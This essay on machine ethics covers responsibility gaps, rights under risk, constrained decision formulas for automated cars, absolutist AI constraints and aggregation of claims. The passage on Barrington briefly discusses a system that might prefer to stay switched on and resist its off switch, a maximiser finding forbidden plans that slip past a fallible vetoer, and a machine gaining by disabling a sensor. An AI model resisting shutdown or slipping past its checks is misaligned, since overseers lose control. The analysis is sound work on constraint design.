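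When an automated system causes harm, someone is often to blame, such as a manufacturer who skipped a test or a commander who ignored a known fault. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that sufficiently autonomous machines will also cause harm for which no human is morally responsible, leaving a "responsibility gap". This gap is a greater obstacle to punishment than to compensation, because punishment requires someone to be at fault, while the duty to pay can fall on whoever caused the harm or benefited from the machine.

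Suppose that human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, and that somebody is answerable for every death. Automated cars would kill 60, with nobody answerable for any. Switching to automated cars would lose something of value, because it is better, other things being equal, if people can put wrongs right. But anyone who kept the human drivers for that reason would accept 40 more deaths a year so that there could be redress. Redress matters because people's rights matter, and preventing the harm protects those rights more directly. The loss of redress could still decide the choice if the two death tolls were close.

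Weapons need different rules from cars because a car's software should reduce harm to everybody, while a weapon must direct harm only at people who have made themselves liable to it, for instance by posing an unjust threat. A weapon programmed to minimise total deaths might kill civilians to end a battle sooner. A rule against ever killing civilians would rule this out, and it could be stricter than the standard for human soldiers, who are sometimes excused because of fear or confusion. It may also matter whether civilian deaths were the aim of an attack or a side effect, as they might be when the target is a factory, and investigators can't tell which if the weapon's software is opaque.

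### Consequentialist replies

*The Rights Objection* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023) sets out several replies to the surgeon case. The most direct is to accept that the surgeon should operate. On this view, each of the five matters as much as the young man, and an impartial, benevolent observer would hope for the outcome in which five people live. It is then hard to see how a moral rule could matter more than what such an observer should hope for.

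Another reply tries to explain the intuition away. Killing innocent people almost always makes things worse, and people are bad at spotting exceptions, so societies do well to teach a strong aversion to it. The aversion then persists in an invented case where the killing would do good. MacAskill and colleagues also suspect a bias towards the status quo. It is by chance that the young man has healthy organs and the other five don't, and a right not to be killed, without a matching right to be saved, protects his good luck. This reply would explain why people might hold the intuition even if it were mistaken, but it doesn't show that the intuition is mistaken, because a useful moral belief can also be true.

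They also argue that rival views do no better. Suppose that killing the young man would provide organs for a million people. An absolutist must still refuse. A moderate lets the surgeon operate, but then has to say how many lives are enough, and any particular number looks arbitrary. Moderates can reply that many sensible thresholds are vague, but a designer can't use a vague threshold, because software needs either a specific number or no exception.

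Utilitarians mostly deny that the killing would have the best results. If the operation became known, people would avoid doctors and some would die of untreated illness. Even a surgeon who felt sure of secrecy would be recklessly risking public trust to save five people. This reply is stronger for a hospital system than for a single surgeon, because a policy built into software affects many hospitals and is hard to keep secret.

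### Machines that follow rules for the sake of results

Hooker reports that nearly all consequentialists think people should not decide by calculating expected value each time. They think people should follow rules against assault, theft, lying and promise-breaking, and rules about helping others and taking special responsibility for their own children and friends. His reasons are ignorance, the time and effort it takes to gather information, errors in calculation, personal bias, and other people's need to feel safe.

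Some of these reasons are weaker for machines, which calculate quickly and don't favour themselves unless somebody has designed them to. The reasons based on ignorance and the need for trust still apply. Teaching rules is also less of an obstacle, since a computer can store a thousand rules, which may be too many for a child to learn.

Hooker's comparison of two decision procedures shows how a rule can produce a better total while rarely picking the best act. The first procedure leads to 990 acts with the best possible results and 10 that end in disaster. The second leads to 1,000 acts that each fall slightly short of the best. If each shortfall loses 1 unit of value and each disaster loses 1,000, the first procedure loses 10,000 units and the second loses 1,000.

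A ban on driving onto an occupied pavement could work in the same way. Suppose a car's brakes fail with three people on the crossing ahead and one person on the pavement. An exception to the ban would let the car swerve whenever its software calculated that this would save a net two lives. Suppose also that real cases arise once in ten million trips, while the software falsely reports one every million trips, and each false report kills a pedestrian. Of every eleven reports, one would be real and save a net two lives, and the other ten would kill ten people needlessly, so a maximiser should leave the exception out.

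### When breaking the rule is better

Suppose the designers know that the report is true, so staying on course will kill three people and swerving will kill one. The argument from error no longer supports the ban. A consequentialist designer can still defend it by citing the fear of pedestrians who know that a car may be programmed to aim at them, but if that fear would do less harm than the exception would prevent, the designer should add the exception. A believer in side constraints might still refuse, because the person on the pavement has the same right however good the sensors are.

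Hooker gives a smaller case in which your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, but nobody saw you and the truth will only annoy her, so lying has the higher expected value. Act-consequentialism, which judges each act by its own results, recommends a general rule against lying but implies that telling the truth here is wrong. It may even recommend blaming someone who followed that rule, if the blame would do good. Hooker finds this combination extremely counterintuitive.

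Part of the difficulty does not arise for machines, because nobody needs to blame the car. An act-consequentialist can defend the designer for choosing the best available policy, despite its occasional bad results, but only if the better exception was impractical to include. In the case on the pavement, including it was practical.

Rule-consequentialism, which Hooker defends, judges acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Telling an employer the truth can therefore be right even when lying would turn out better. Critics say it is incoherent to follow a rule for the sake of good consequences when breaking it would have better ones. Hooker answers that the case for the theory need not start from a commitment to maximise the good. He defends it mainly on the ground that it gives an impartial principle that fits people's considered moral judgements better than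 its rivals do.

He also includes an overriding rule to prevent disasters. It applies only when the stakes are high, so it doesn't require people to break a promise for a slightly better result. A single death can count as a disaster if it can be prevented only by breaking a minor promise, so the surgeon could ask why five deaths don't count. Presumably the threshold must rise with the seriousness of the act, and a rule-consequentialist would set it high for killing because people would live in fear if surgeons could kill them for their organs. The young man's protection then depends on what would happen if everyone accepted a weaker rule, whereas Nozick would protect him regardless.

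### What people approve of and what they would buy

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan surveyed Americans about automated cars for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). In one study, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But as Hübner and White point out, a majority said they would not buy a car that would sacrifice its occupants to reduce deaths, and objected to regulations requiring such cars.

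The answers may be consistent, since a person can think an outcome would be better without thinking she is obliged to die for it. A government owes equal regard to passengers and pedestrians, so it may not have the same freedom to favour anyone, and buyers' preferences don't settle what regulators should require.

Bonnefon and colleagues warned that requiring automated cars to minimise harm could delay their adoption and so cause more deaths than it prevented. Suppose that a country has 30,000 road deaths a year, that automated cars would halve them, and that the harm-minimising rule would save a further 100 lives a year. A one-month delay would then lead to 1,250 more deaths, which is more than the rule would prevent in twelve years. These figures are invented, but a consequentialist regulator would need real ones, and surveys of buyers could help to supply them.

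The surveys are weaker evidence about rights. Hübner and White observe that the pictures researchers show people generally put every possible victim on the road or stepping onto it. Respondents who favour fewer deaths in these scenes have not agreed that a car may drive into a café to reduce deaths. Even if a large majority did agree, that would not show it to be right, just as a vote among the five patients would not entitle the surgeon to operate.

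Language models give even less reliable guidance. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did when breaking a moral rule would produce a better total. A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. A designer who asked such a model whether a car should swerve, and then whether it should stay in its lane, might get "no" both times. Newer models may behave differently.

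## Respecting rights when harm is only probable

A side constraint might forbid a car from ever driving into anyone on the pavement, but the car's software can only estimate the chance that somebody is there, such as a 0.2 per cent chance that a person is standing behind a parked van. Nearly every action carries some chance of violating a right, so a designer who wants a constraint also needs a rule for how much risk it allows.

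A ban only on actions that are certain to violate a right would hardly ever apply, because machines and people are almost never certain of anything. A designer could instead give violations infinite weight, give them a large but finite weight, or set a limit on their probability.

### Three versions of a constraint

If a killing counts as infinitely bad, so does any chance of one, because infinity multiplied by a positive probability is still infinity. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of killing somebody would outweigh every benefit of a journey. Staying at home carries some risk too, so every option scores minus infinity and the machine can't rank them. A designer can fix this by having the machine compare the chances of a killing first and use other benefits only to break ties. But exact ties almost never occur, so the machine would accept any delay or expense to lower the chance from 1.0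 to 0.9 in a billion.

A probability limit avoids this. Suppose a machine may not take any action with more than a 1 per cent chance of violating somebody's rights, and below that limit weighs good outcomes against bad ones in the ordinary way. It may then take an action with a 0.8 per cent chance of a violation. If it takes two such actions and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.992², or about 1.6 per cent. After a thousand, the chance is over 99.9 per cent, even though the rule allows each action.

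A rule that gives killing a finite weight might count it as a million times worse than an hour's delay. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing somebody then counts as much as a delay of 0.1 hours, so a car may take that chance to save more than six minutes. Over ten million such trips, the cars would kill one person on average and save more than a million hours. The rule treats repeated risks consistently, because ten million small risks count exactly ten million times as much as one. But killing is no longer ruled out, and the car may even kill somebody for certain if that saves enough people enough time.

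It is hard to find a position between treating rights as fixed limits and weighing violations of them against benefits. As Barrington (2022) explains in *Deontological decision theory*, if some benefit can justify a small risk of violating a right, a larger benefit should apparently be able to justify a larger risk.

### Two skiers and a million trials

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) uses the problem of risk to attack absolutist theories, which forbid certain kinds of action whatever the consequences. In its main case, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Nobody knows for sure whether he is doing it on purpose. If he isn't, shooting him may count as intentionally killing an innocent person.

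Suppose an absolutist allows the shot when the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5 per cent. Now imagine two such skiers on separate slopes, each with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. The argument runs as follows:

1. Shooting either skier is permissible, whether or not you shoot the other.
2. If each of two actions is permissible whether or not you do the other, doing both is permissible.
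3. Shooting both carries a 7.8 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, which is above the limit, so it is impermissible.

These three claims can't all be true. The clause "whether or not" in premise 2 matters, as an example in Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) shows. A technician can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but the bomb explodes if she cuts both. Cutting the red wire is permissible only if she doesn't cut the blue one, so the bomb is not a counterexample to premise 2. The skiers' cases, by contrast, are independent of each other.

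Huemer extends the argument to every theory on which some consideration outranks any quantity of some lesser good. Derek Parfit, for example, suggested that no amount of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose a donor has $20,000, and two artists need $10,000 each to continue working. Each gift's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the limit, so each would do more good if it went to the poor. The chance that at least one of the two gifts produces a masterpiece is above the limit, so the theory implies that the donor should support both artists, even though it judges each gift a mistake on its own.

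An absolutist can deny that the actions are independent. On this reply, someone who has shot one skier has used up most of the permitted risk and may not shoot the other. Huemer thinks this is plausible for two actions but not for a policy. Suppose the permitted risk is 1 per cent, and a court convicts only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is below a thousandth of that, or one in 100,000. After a million convictions at that level of risk, the court would still almost certainly have punished an innocent person, so the reply would rule out nearly any system of criminal justice in a large society.

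If a single tally covers everyone, the standard of proof must rise with every trial anywhere in the country. If each person has a separate tally, a juror who once convicted somebody with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent might need 99 per cent certainty in the next trial, while a new juror needs only 95. Huemer concludes that a constraint should have a finite weight W, so that a probability p of violating it counts as p × W. He adds that this weight could still be so large that only extreme circumstances would justify violating a right.

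### What one person can object to

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008), Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend the probability limit against Jackson and Smith. Their defence applies when a constraint comes from what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to a high chance of being shot while innocent. But no individual faces the combined 7.8 per cent risk that one skier or the other is shot while innocent, so no one can object to it. Similarly, a justice system is certain to punish some innocent people, while each defendant faces only a small risk.

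Huemer responds to a view of this kind with the example of a soldier in a just war who can end the war in any of three ways. All three would save many more lives than they take, and the limit on the risk to any innocent person is 10 per cent.

| Way of ending the war | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Innocent people killed on average |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.1 |
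| Bomb a building that holds either 500 civilians or 500 soldiers | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random | 10% | 1,000,000 |

Only shooting the brother exceeds the limit, so a soldier forced to choose between shooting him and destroying a city would have to destroy the city. The limit protects each individual from a concentrated risk but does not cap the number of victims.

In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) imagines a man whose car will release a virus if he drives to buy running shoes. The virus will spread around the world until it reaches the one person who is not immune at that moment, and will kill them. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, far below any sensible limit. It is still wrong for the man to drive to the shop, because he is virtually certain to kill somebody. The victim will have a complaint, and the man could have foreseen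 that someone would.

### Kinds of action instead of probabilities

Tenenbaum replies to Jackson and Smith that moral rules apply to kinds of action, rather than multiplying an action's badness by its probability. He argues that changing the risk can change which kind of action somebody is performing. He gives three sample rules: do not kill; do not endanger a life except for a very significant good; and trivial risks are acceptable for small goods.

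The boundaries between these kinds are vague, and he doubts that probabilities alone determine them. He jokes that he is an average-to-poor driver but such a terrible shot that a passenger in his car might be more likely to die than if he fired a few bullets at them from ten metres. Even so, only the shooting counts as endangering the person.

Knowledge also affects which actions are available. A host with a duty not to serve meat to vegetarian guests can't rely on an estimate that a guest from Texas probably eats meat. The host has to find out, and can stop asking once the guest has answered. Similarly, a jury may convict if it knows that the defendant is guilty. This rule contains no probabilities that could add up to exceed a limit.

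Tenenbaum admits that a similar problem returns. A soldier may know each time he shoots that his target is an aggressor, but also that in a long enough war he will shoot somebody innocent by mistake. Tenenbaum accepts that a series of actions can be impermissible even when every action in it is permissible, and he considers this an advantage of his view. Sometimes the series is the same kind of action as a single risky one, so firing six guns that each have one bullet in six chambers is no better than firing one gun with a much higher chance of going off. In other cases the series is a different kind of action, as setting up a justice system is different from holding one trial.

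### Duties within decision theory

Seth Lazar has taken the opposite approach and tried to make decision theory fit duties. In *Duty and Doubt*, he argues that the main assumptions of simple decision theory should not put off deontologists, who think that duties and constraints limit the pursuit of good results. Tenenbaum reports that in another paper Lazar treats passing an expected-value test as sufficient for an action to be permissible, but not necessary, so an action that fails the test is not automatically wrong.

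Lazar has also identified difficulties that arise when risky choices are repeated. In *Anton's Game*, Lazar (2016) asks whether people have separate moral reasons against imposing risks, how much tiny probabilities matter, and whether past harms should affect later choices. *Ethics and Expectations* describes a related case in which a villain has built a trolley track with a lever. If nobody pulls the lever, the trolley kills whoever is on the main track and stops. If someone pulls it, the trolley goes at random either to a track where it stops or around a loop, where it kills whoever is there and returns to the lever.

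Suppose that five people are on the main track, nobody is on the stopping track, one new person is on the loop each time, and pulling the lever is equally likely to lead to the stopping track or the loop. Someone who always pulls the lever kills one person on average, whereas five die if they do nothing. But there is a 1-in-64 chance that at least six people will die on the loop. After five deaths, the choice is the same as it was at the start, so expected value still favours pulling. A person with a fixed limit of five killings would stop there, and the deaths on the main track would bring the total to ten, when one more pull might have kept it at five. Neither answer is comfortable, but this is a reason to doubt the fixed limit.

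### When one designer makes every choice

All these replies were first developed for individuals who each make a few choices. A designer who writes the software for a million cars controls far more choices and can predict their combined results before any car leaves the factory.

A limit on each person's risk gives the designer of a fleet of automated cars too much freedom. If 60 million people each face a one-in-100,000 chance of being killed by the fleet each year, nobody's risk is high, but the cars will kill about 600 people a year. The limit can also fail to protect an individual if it applies separately to each encounter. Suppose a cyclist meets 5,000 automated cars a year, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of killing her. Over 20 years, her risk of being killed is 9.5 per cent. To respect her claim, the designer must add up the risks she faces from all the cars, which is practical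 only because one company controls them.

Tenenbaum's approach faces a different difficulty because software works with numbers. A detector may assign a 99.7 per cent probability to an object on the road being a plastic bag. Before the car can act on the rule "do not drive over people", somebody has to decide whether 99.7 per cent counts as knowing that it is a bag, and that decision sets a probability limit.

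His treatment of series of actions is more useful. In one example, a man brings his dog to an office where one unknown colleague is severely allergic. The dog is dangerous only if it gets stuck in a lift with her, which is very unlikely, so he may bring it. Then he becomes the lift attendant and spends every working day in the lift with the dog. Each ride is as safe as before, but taking the job commits him to all of them. Releasing a fleet is the same kind of commitment, so the designer has to justify the whole series of trips rather than each trip separately.

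The designer of a fleet of self-driving cars cannot promise that it will never violate anyone's rights, since the only way to keep that promise would be to release no cars. The designer can still promise that no car will knowingly drive into somebody who is not already in danger, and separately limit how much accidental harm the fleet causes. These two constraints need different formulas.

### Constraints in engineering formulas

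Engineers often describe a repeated choice as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes its current state and takes an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. A policy may also choose at random among the actions available in a state. In a constrained Markov decision process, the policy produces a total reward R and a total cost C, and the designer sets a limit d:

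maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

If C counts deaths and d is one death per million trips, the policy may not kill more people than that on average.

A limit on the average number of deaths can permit a violation that is certain to kill someone, if it is rare enough. Suppose the limit is one death per million trips, and once in every two million trips a car can save a great deal of time by driving through a person it can see clearly and would certainly kill. Always doing so would cause an average of half a death per million trips, which is within the limit, so a system that gains enough reward from the saved time will do it. If the opportunity arises once in 500,000 trips, always taking it would cause two deaths per million trips, but the system can still meet the limit exactly by tossing a coin each time and killing the person on heads.

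The mathematics explains why this happens. In standard cases, a policy that solves the constrained problem also maximises

E[R] − λ · E[C]

for some number λ of zero or more. This λ is the price of a death in units of reward. The designer chooses the limit instead of the price, but the system then behaves as though it were paying a price.

A chance constraint limits a probability instead of an average:

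P(C > c) ≤ δ.

For example, c might be zero deaths and δ one in a million per trip. This version treats a crash that kills 50 people the same as one that kills one person. It also permits the rare deliberate killing, because the chance of one on any trip is one in two million, which is below δ. To keep the total chance of a violation over n trips below δ, a designer can limit the chance on each trip to δ / n. Keeping the total below 1 per cent over ten million trips would require a risk of no more than one in a billion per trip.

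Under a lexical ordering, the system compares expected violations first and reward second, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before looking at the next. Action a ranks above action b if

E[C | a] < E[C | b], or E[C | a] = E[C | b] and E[R | a] > E[R | b].

This is the tie-breaking version of infinite weight, so a tiny difference in risk decides nearly everything.

A filter works like a side constraint. In state s, the system first makes a list of permitted actions,

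A_permitted(s) = {a : P(violation | s, a) ≤ δ},

and then takes the one with the highest expected reward. The probability here is the one the car has at the moment of choice, after its sensors have detected the person. That probability is close to 1, so the filter forbids the killing however rarely such situations arise.

| Method | Kill a visible person to save time, once in two million trips | Accept a one-in-a-billion risk to save an hour |
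|---|---|---|
| Average limit of one death per million trips | Allowed | Allowed within the limit |
| Chance limit of one in a million per trip | Allowed | Allowed within the limit |
| Lexical ordering | Forbidden | Forbidden if a safer option exists |
| Filter at one in a million per action | Forbidden if another action passes | Allowed any number of times |

The filter assesses each action separately, so it misses risk that accumulates. If a car takes 100 actions on every trip, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody, every action passes but the risk per trip is one in 10,000. An average limit would catch this. Since each method prevents what the other allows, a designer has good reason to combine a filter on what the car may knowingly do with a limit on the total harm from what the filter allows.

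A filter also needs a fallback for when no option passes, as when a car's brakes have failed and every path carries a high risk. The fallback in Geisslinger and colleagues' trajectory planner is to minimise risk alone.

Software can combine several of these elements. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with a list of forbidden states and a ranking of benefits in which nothing in a lower class can outweigh anything in a higher one. For each possible result of an action, the system checks whether the decision would seem flawed in hindsight, given what was known at the time. If no action passes for every result, the system chooses the one that is most acceptable in its most probable outcomes. Kolker and colleagues recognise that a probability limit could help apply a ban, but warn that tying the limit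 to an action's benefits could turn the theory into an elaborate form of utilitarianism.

### Absolute constraints for AI

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes that developers train advanced AI systems with absolute constraints. His version modifies the lexical ordering to tolerate small risks. Every action gets an expected duty score, which measures the violations it is likely to involve. The system rounds these scores to the nearest multiple of some number and compares the rounded scores first. If they are equal, it takes the action with the higher expected value.

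Suppose each killing scores −1 and the system rounds expected scores to the nearest 0.1. A 1 per cent chance of killing one person scores −0.01, which rounds to zero, so the system weighs ordinary benefits and drawbacks to decide whether to take the risk. A 30 per cent chance scores −0.3, and no benefit can justify it if an alternative rounds to zero.

Other philosophers have proposed rounding small probabilities to zero, and Barrington lists Lee-Stronach's *Moral Priorities under Risk* among the defences of this approach. Barrington objects that rounding ignores how many people are at risk. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people would count as zero, just like the same chance of killing one. In Barrington's own system, the chance of killing a billion scores −1,000 and remains decisive.

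Rounding also helps when every option is dangerous. If one action has a 30 per cent chance of killing somebody and another has a 30.0001 per cent chance but would cure billions of headaches, both scores round to −0.3 and the system can choose the cure. Scores still jump suddenly, because 34.9 per cent rounds to −0.3 and 35.1 per cent rounds to −0.4.

Barrington sees four safety benefits:

- **A failsafe.** If an AI system wants to kill millions of people, it is much likelier that its goals are wrong than that killing them is right. Suppose the chance of the former is one in a thousand beforehand and the chance of the latter is one in a billion. The odds are then a million to one that the system should not do it.
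- **Protection from a mistaken kind of success.** A system that maximised wellbeing might replace people with beings who turn resources into happiness more efficiently. Training it to believe falsely that humans are more valuable could distort its other beliefs, whereas a constraint can stop the replacement without any false belief.
- **Safer learning.** A system that learns by trial and error has to try actions that may not be the best. A constraint can stop it from trying catastrophic ones even once.
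- **Control by its creators.** A system might prefer to stay switched on but have a duty not to interfere with its off switch. Its designers would not have to make it exactly indifferent to whether anyone pressed the switch, which has proved very difficult.

These arguments concern what constraints could do in principle. Barrington adds that the constraints need precise wording, since a system forbidden to kill people could instead make their lives so miserable that they kill themselves.

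Barrington suggests two ways to train such a system. One would punish it for taking an unacceptable risk even when the result was good, as when it prescribed a headache pill with a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient and the patient recovered. The other would pair a maximiser, which suggests actions, with a separate vetoer that blocks the forbidden ones. He expects the maximiser to learn that forbidden plans are worthless because the vetoer will stop them.

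That holds only if the vetoer rarely makes mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 forbidden plans would all score higher than the best permitted one, and that the vetoer has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of missing each. The chance that at least one gets through is 63 per cent, and a maximiser that finds such a plan will choose it over every permitted one. This is similar to the optimiser's curse, because searching many options for the highest score also finds those on which the check has failed.

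### The price of not looking

Barrington accepts that his system breaks the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's axioms. Under this principle, as under the full-information principle that Francis and Karhu gave up, if you should do something however the facts turn out, you should do it now. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers contains a bullet. If the bullet is in the firing position, pulling the trigger will kill Amber but save many other people. Otherwise, it will only frighten her.

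Ronnie's duty would forbid him to pull the trigger if he knew the gun would fire, and he would have no reason to frighten Amber if he knew it wouldn't. But while he doesn't know, he should pull it, because a 1 per cent chance of killing her rounds to zero and the expected number of lives saved is large enough.

Barrington denies that this makes the system irrational, because someone who accepts duties does not judge actions only by their results. But if somebody offered to show Ronnie where the bullet was, he would do better by the system's own ranking to refuse, since either answer would stop him from pulling the trigger. This is troubling for machines, because one that followed the system could gain from switching off a sensor that might reveal a person in its path. It would help if a designer added Tenenbaum's duty to find out before acting as a further constraint.

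Repetition is also a problem for rounding small probabilities down to zero. If a hundred separate actions each have a 1 per cent chance of killing somebody, each risk rounds to zero, but together they have a 63 per cent chance of killing at least one person. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as an agent takes more risks. Applying this to a fleet raises Huemer's question about juries again. If each car's risks are counted separately, a million cars can each take the full amount of risk allowed. If the risks are counted across the fleet, what one car may do depends on the risks other cars have already taken.

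### Weighting moral theories by confidence

A designer who is unsure whether constraints are absolute, or whether they exist at all, could try to include that doubt in the calculation. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, discuss the best-known method, maximising expected choiceworthiness. Each moral theory t gives an action a score t(a), and the designer has some degree of confidence c(t), called a credence, in each theory. The system takes the action with the highest value of

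Σ c(t) · t(a).

This resembles ordinary expected value, with theories in place of possible outcomes. It can recommend an action that no theory ranks first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example from Frank Jackson in which the uncertainty is about facts. A doctor can treat a minor skin complaint with a drug that will probably help but not cure it, or with one of two others. One of these is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but she can't tell which is which. The partial remedy is the sensible choice, although she knows that one of the other two would be better.

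Constraints are hard to include in a sum that weights each moral theory's score by the credence given to that theory. If a theory gives killing a score of minus infinity, then even a 1 per cent credence in that theory decides every question about killing. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. If the score is finite, a large enough benefit on another theory can outweigh it. For example, a killing that scores −1,000,000 on a theory with 5 per cent credence contributes only −50,000 to the total.

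Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a system's credence in a moral theory should depend on the situation. In their example, a small firefighting robot can save only one of two rooms in a burning hospital. The left room contains insulin that many diabetics will need if a military blockade continues, and the right one contains an unconscious patient. The robot has too little time and computing power to predict the blockade reliably. They therefore reduce the robot's credence in utilitarianism when scoring the left room, because utilitarianism depends on that prediction, unlike a rule to save people in immediate danger.

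In the version with utilitarianism and that rule, the adjustment does not change the choice. The starting credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for the rule. The left room scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under the rule, while the right room scores 0 and 3. Weighted by credence, the right room's total is 1.2 and the left room's is 0.6. One of the adjustments that Szabo and Modgil propose lowers the left room's total to 0.2 and leaves the right room's at 1.2.

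Another version does change the choice. It replaces the rule with a theory that follows a rule where one exists and otherwise calculates consequences. The robot now has trouble with every calculation, but not with the rule that applies to the patient. The adjusted credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room but become 0.13 and 0.87 for the right.

| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | 1 | 0 |
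| Score on the mixed theory | 4 | 3 |
| Total with the original credences | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Total with the adjusted credences | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer the left room, yet the robot goes to the right. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of methods. They compare it to Simpson's paradox and consider it acceptable.

The comparison with Simpson's paradox seems to count against them. In the kidney stone example, the remedy was to apply the same mix of patients to both operations. The equivalent here is to use the same credences for both rooms, and the left room then wins with either set of credences. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Adding 4 to both utilitarian scores leaves that theory's comparison between the rooms unchanged, but the totals become 4.6 for the left room and 3.13 for the right, so the robot's choice changes.

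Adjusting credences to the situation would also weaken constraints when they may matter most. Szabo and Modgil suggest lowering credence in rules in novel circumstances, and give the sensible example of an ambulance that needs to enter a park where vehicles are banned. But a machine whose calculations appear to strongly favour killing somebody is also in novel circumstances, and Barrington's failsafe is useful only if the machine's credence in the constraint does not fall then.

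## Adding up the claims of different people

A machine that never violates anybody's rights still has to decide whom to help when it can't help everyone. A dispatch system with one free ambulance wrongs nobody merely by sending it to one address rather than another. An outcome-maximising rule makes such choices by adding the gains and losses of different people into one total, which is called interpersonal aggregation. Some philosophers think it is a mistake to add them together at all.

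### One person's loss and another's gain

An hour of pain at the dentist is worth it if it saves you from years of toothache, because the person who bears the pain also gets the benefit. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as though its members were a single person. He concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Nozick makes the same point in his defence of side constraints, arguing that other people's gains don't compensate the person who loses.

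One person's gain doesn't compensate another person for a loss, a point philosophers call the separateness of persons. Utilitarians can reply that they never assumed it did. They give each person's gain or loss the same weight as anyone else's, and add them up because each additional person who benefits is another reason to act. Separateness doesn't refute this reasoning by itself, so critics such as Rawls also need cases in which adding gives the wrong answer.

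Scanlon gave the best-known example against adding up different people's claims in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and it is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station would have to stop broadcasting for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks the station should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's.

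Someone might say that the station violates Jones's rights by leaving the current on. *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution* (Rüger 2020) avoids this complication with a case in which you can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare some number of other people a mild headache. Nobody has made Ann ill, and curing the headaches instead would not use her as a means. Many people still think that no number of headaches would justify letting her die.

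The objection to adding up claims is independent of the objection from rights. Tomlin points out in *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) that you can add up everybody's claims when deciding whom to save and still deny that anyone may kill one person to save the larger group. You can also reject adding and still be a consequentialist, if you think that no number of headaches is as bad as a death and that people should always bring about the best outcome.

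### How small gains outweigh a large loss

If one person stands to lose L and each of n others stands to gain g, the total favours the others once n is greater than L/g. For any g above zero, some n is large enough. Suppose that Jones would lose 10,000 units of welfare by waiting and that each viewer would lose 0.01 from the interruption. The two sides balance at a million viewers, and a World Cup match can have far more. If each viewer's loss were a hundred times smaller, the two sides would balance at a hundred million.

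The same sum can arise in traffic control. Suppose a city's automated traffic lights turn green for approaching ambulances and hold up everyone else. Ending this priority would save each of 10 million road users 5 seconds a day, or nearly 580 years in total every year, but one more patient a year would die because they reached hospital too late. If that patient would have lived another 40 years, and a second at a red light is a tenth as bad as a second of lost life, the time saved is equivalent to 58 years of life, which is more than the 40 the patient would lose. Software that minimised the total loss would therefore end the priority.

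In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross defends full aggregation, on which enough headaches outweigh a death, by comparing it with speed limits. A lower national limit would save lives, but most people see nothing wrong with a higher one, whose main benefit is that many drivers arrive a little sooner.

His opponents can answer that drivers share both the risk and the convenience, so a higher limit may improve everyone's prospects without adding up different people's claims. The traffic-light policy could also improve everyone's prospects. If everybody is equally likely to need the ambulance, each person saves half an hour each year and accepts a one-in-10-million chance of death, an average loss of about two minutes of life. But like other arguments from acceptance in advance, this answer fails when people know their positions, for example if those who call ambulances are mostly too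 old or ill to drive. Anyone who still accepts the policy in that case is much closer to Norcross's view.

Norcross's second argument moves from death to headaches in small steps. Some number of slightly lesser injuries is worse than one death, some larger number of slightly milder injuries is worse still, and so on down to headaches. If each step holds and "worse than" is transitive, then enough headaches are worse than a death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the steps or deny transitivity.

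### Tossing a coin between one and five

John Taurek rejected adding up claims in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He considered a version of Foot's scarce-drug case, in which the drug can save either one patient or five others. If he had no special tie to any of them, he would toss a coin to give all six the same chance of survival. He argued that none of the five stands to lose more than the one patient does, because each would lose only their own life and nobody would suffer all five losses.

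Tossing a coin seems much harder to defend if the larger group contains a million people, so some critics of adding up claims have looked for another reason to save the greater number. They argue that the one patient's claim balances the equal claim of one of the five. The other four also have claims, with no opposing claims to balance them, and tossing a coin would ignore those four.

Kamm thinks there is a limit to such tie-breaking. If you can either save Ann's life, or save Bob's life and also cure Carl's sore throat, then letting any additional benefit break the tie means saving Bob because of Carl's sore throat. Kamm thinks a sore throat is too trivial to be the reason one person is saved rather than another.

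Another way to avoid adding claims is to compare people in pairs and help whoever has the strongest claim. This rule requires saving Ann rather than curing the headaches, as expected, but it also requires saving her rather than preventing any number of other people from becoming permanently paralysed in the legs. Rüger finds the second result at least as implausible as letting her die to cure headaches.

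### A rule that adds only some claims

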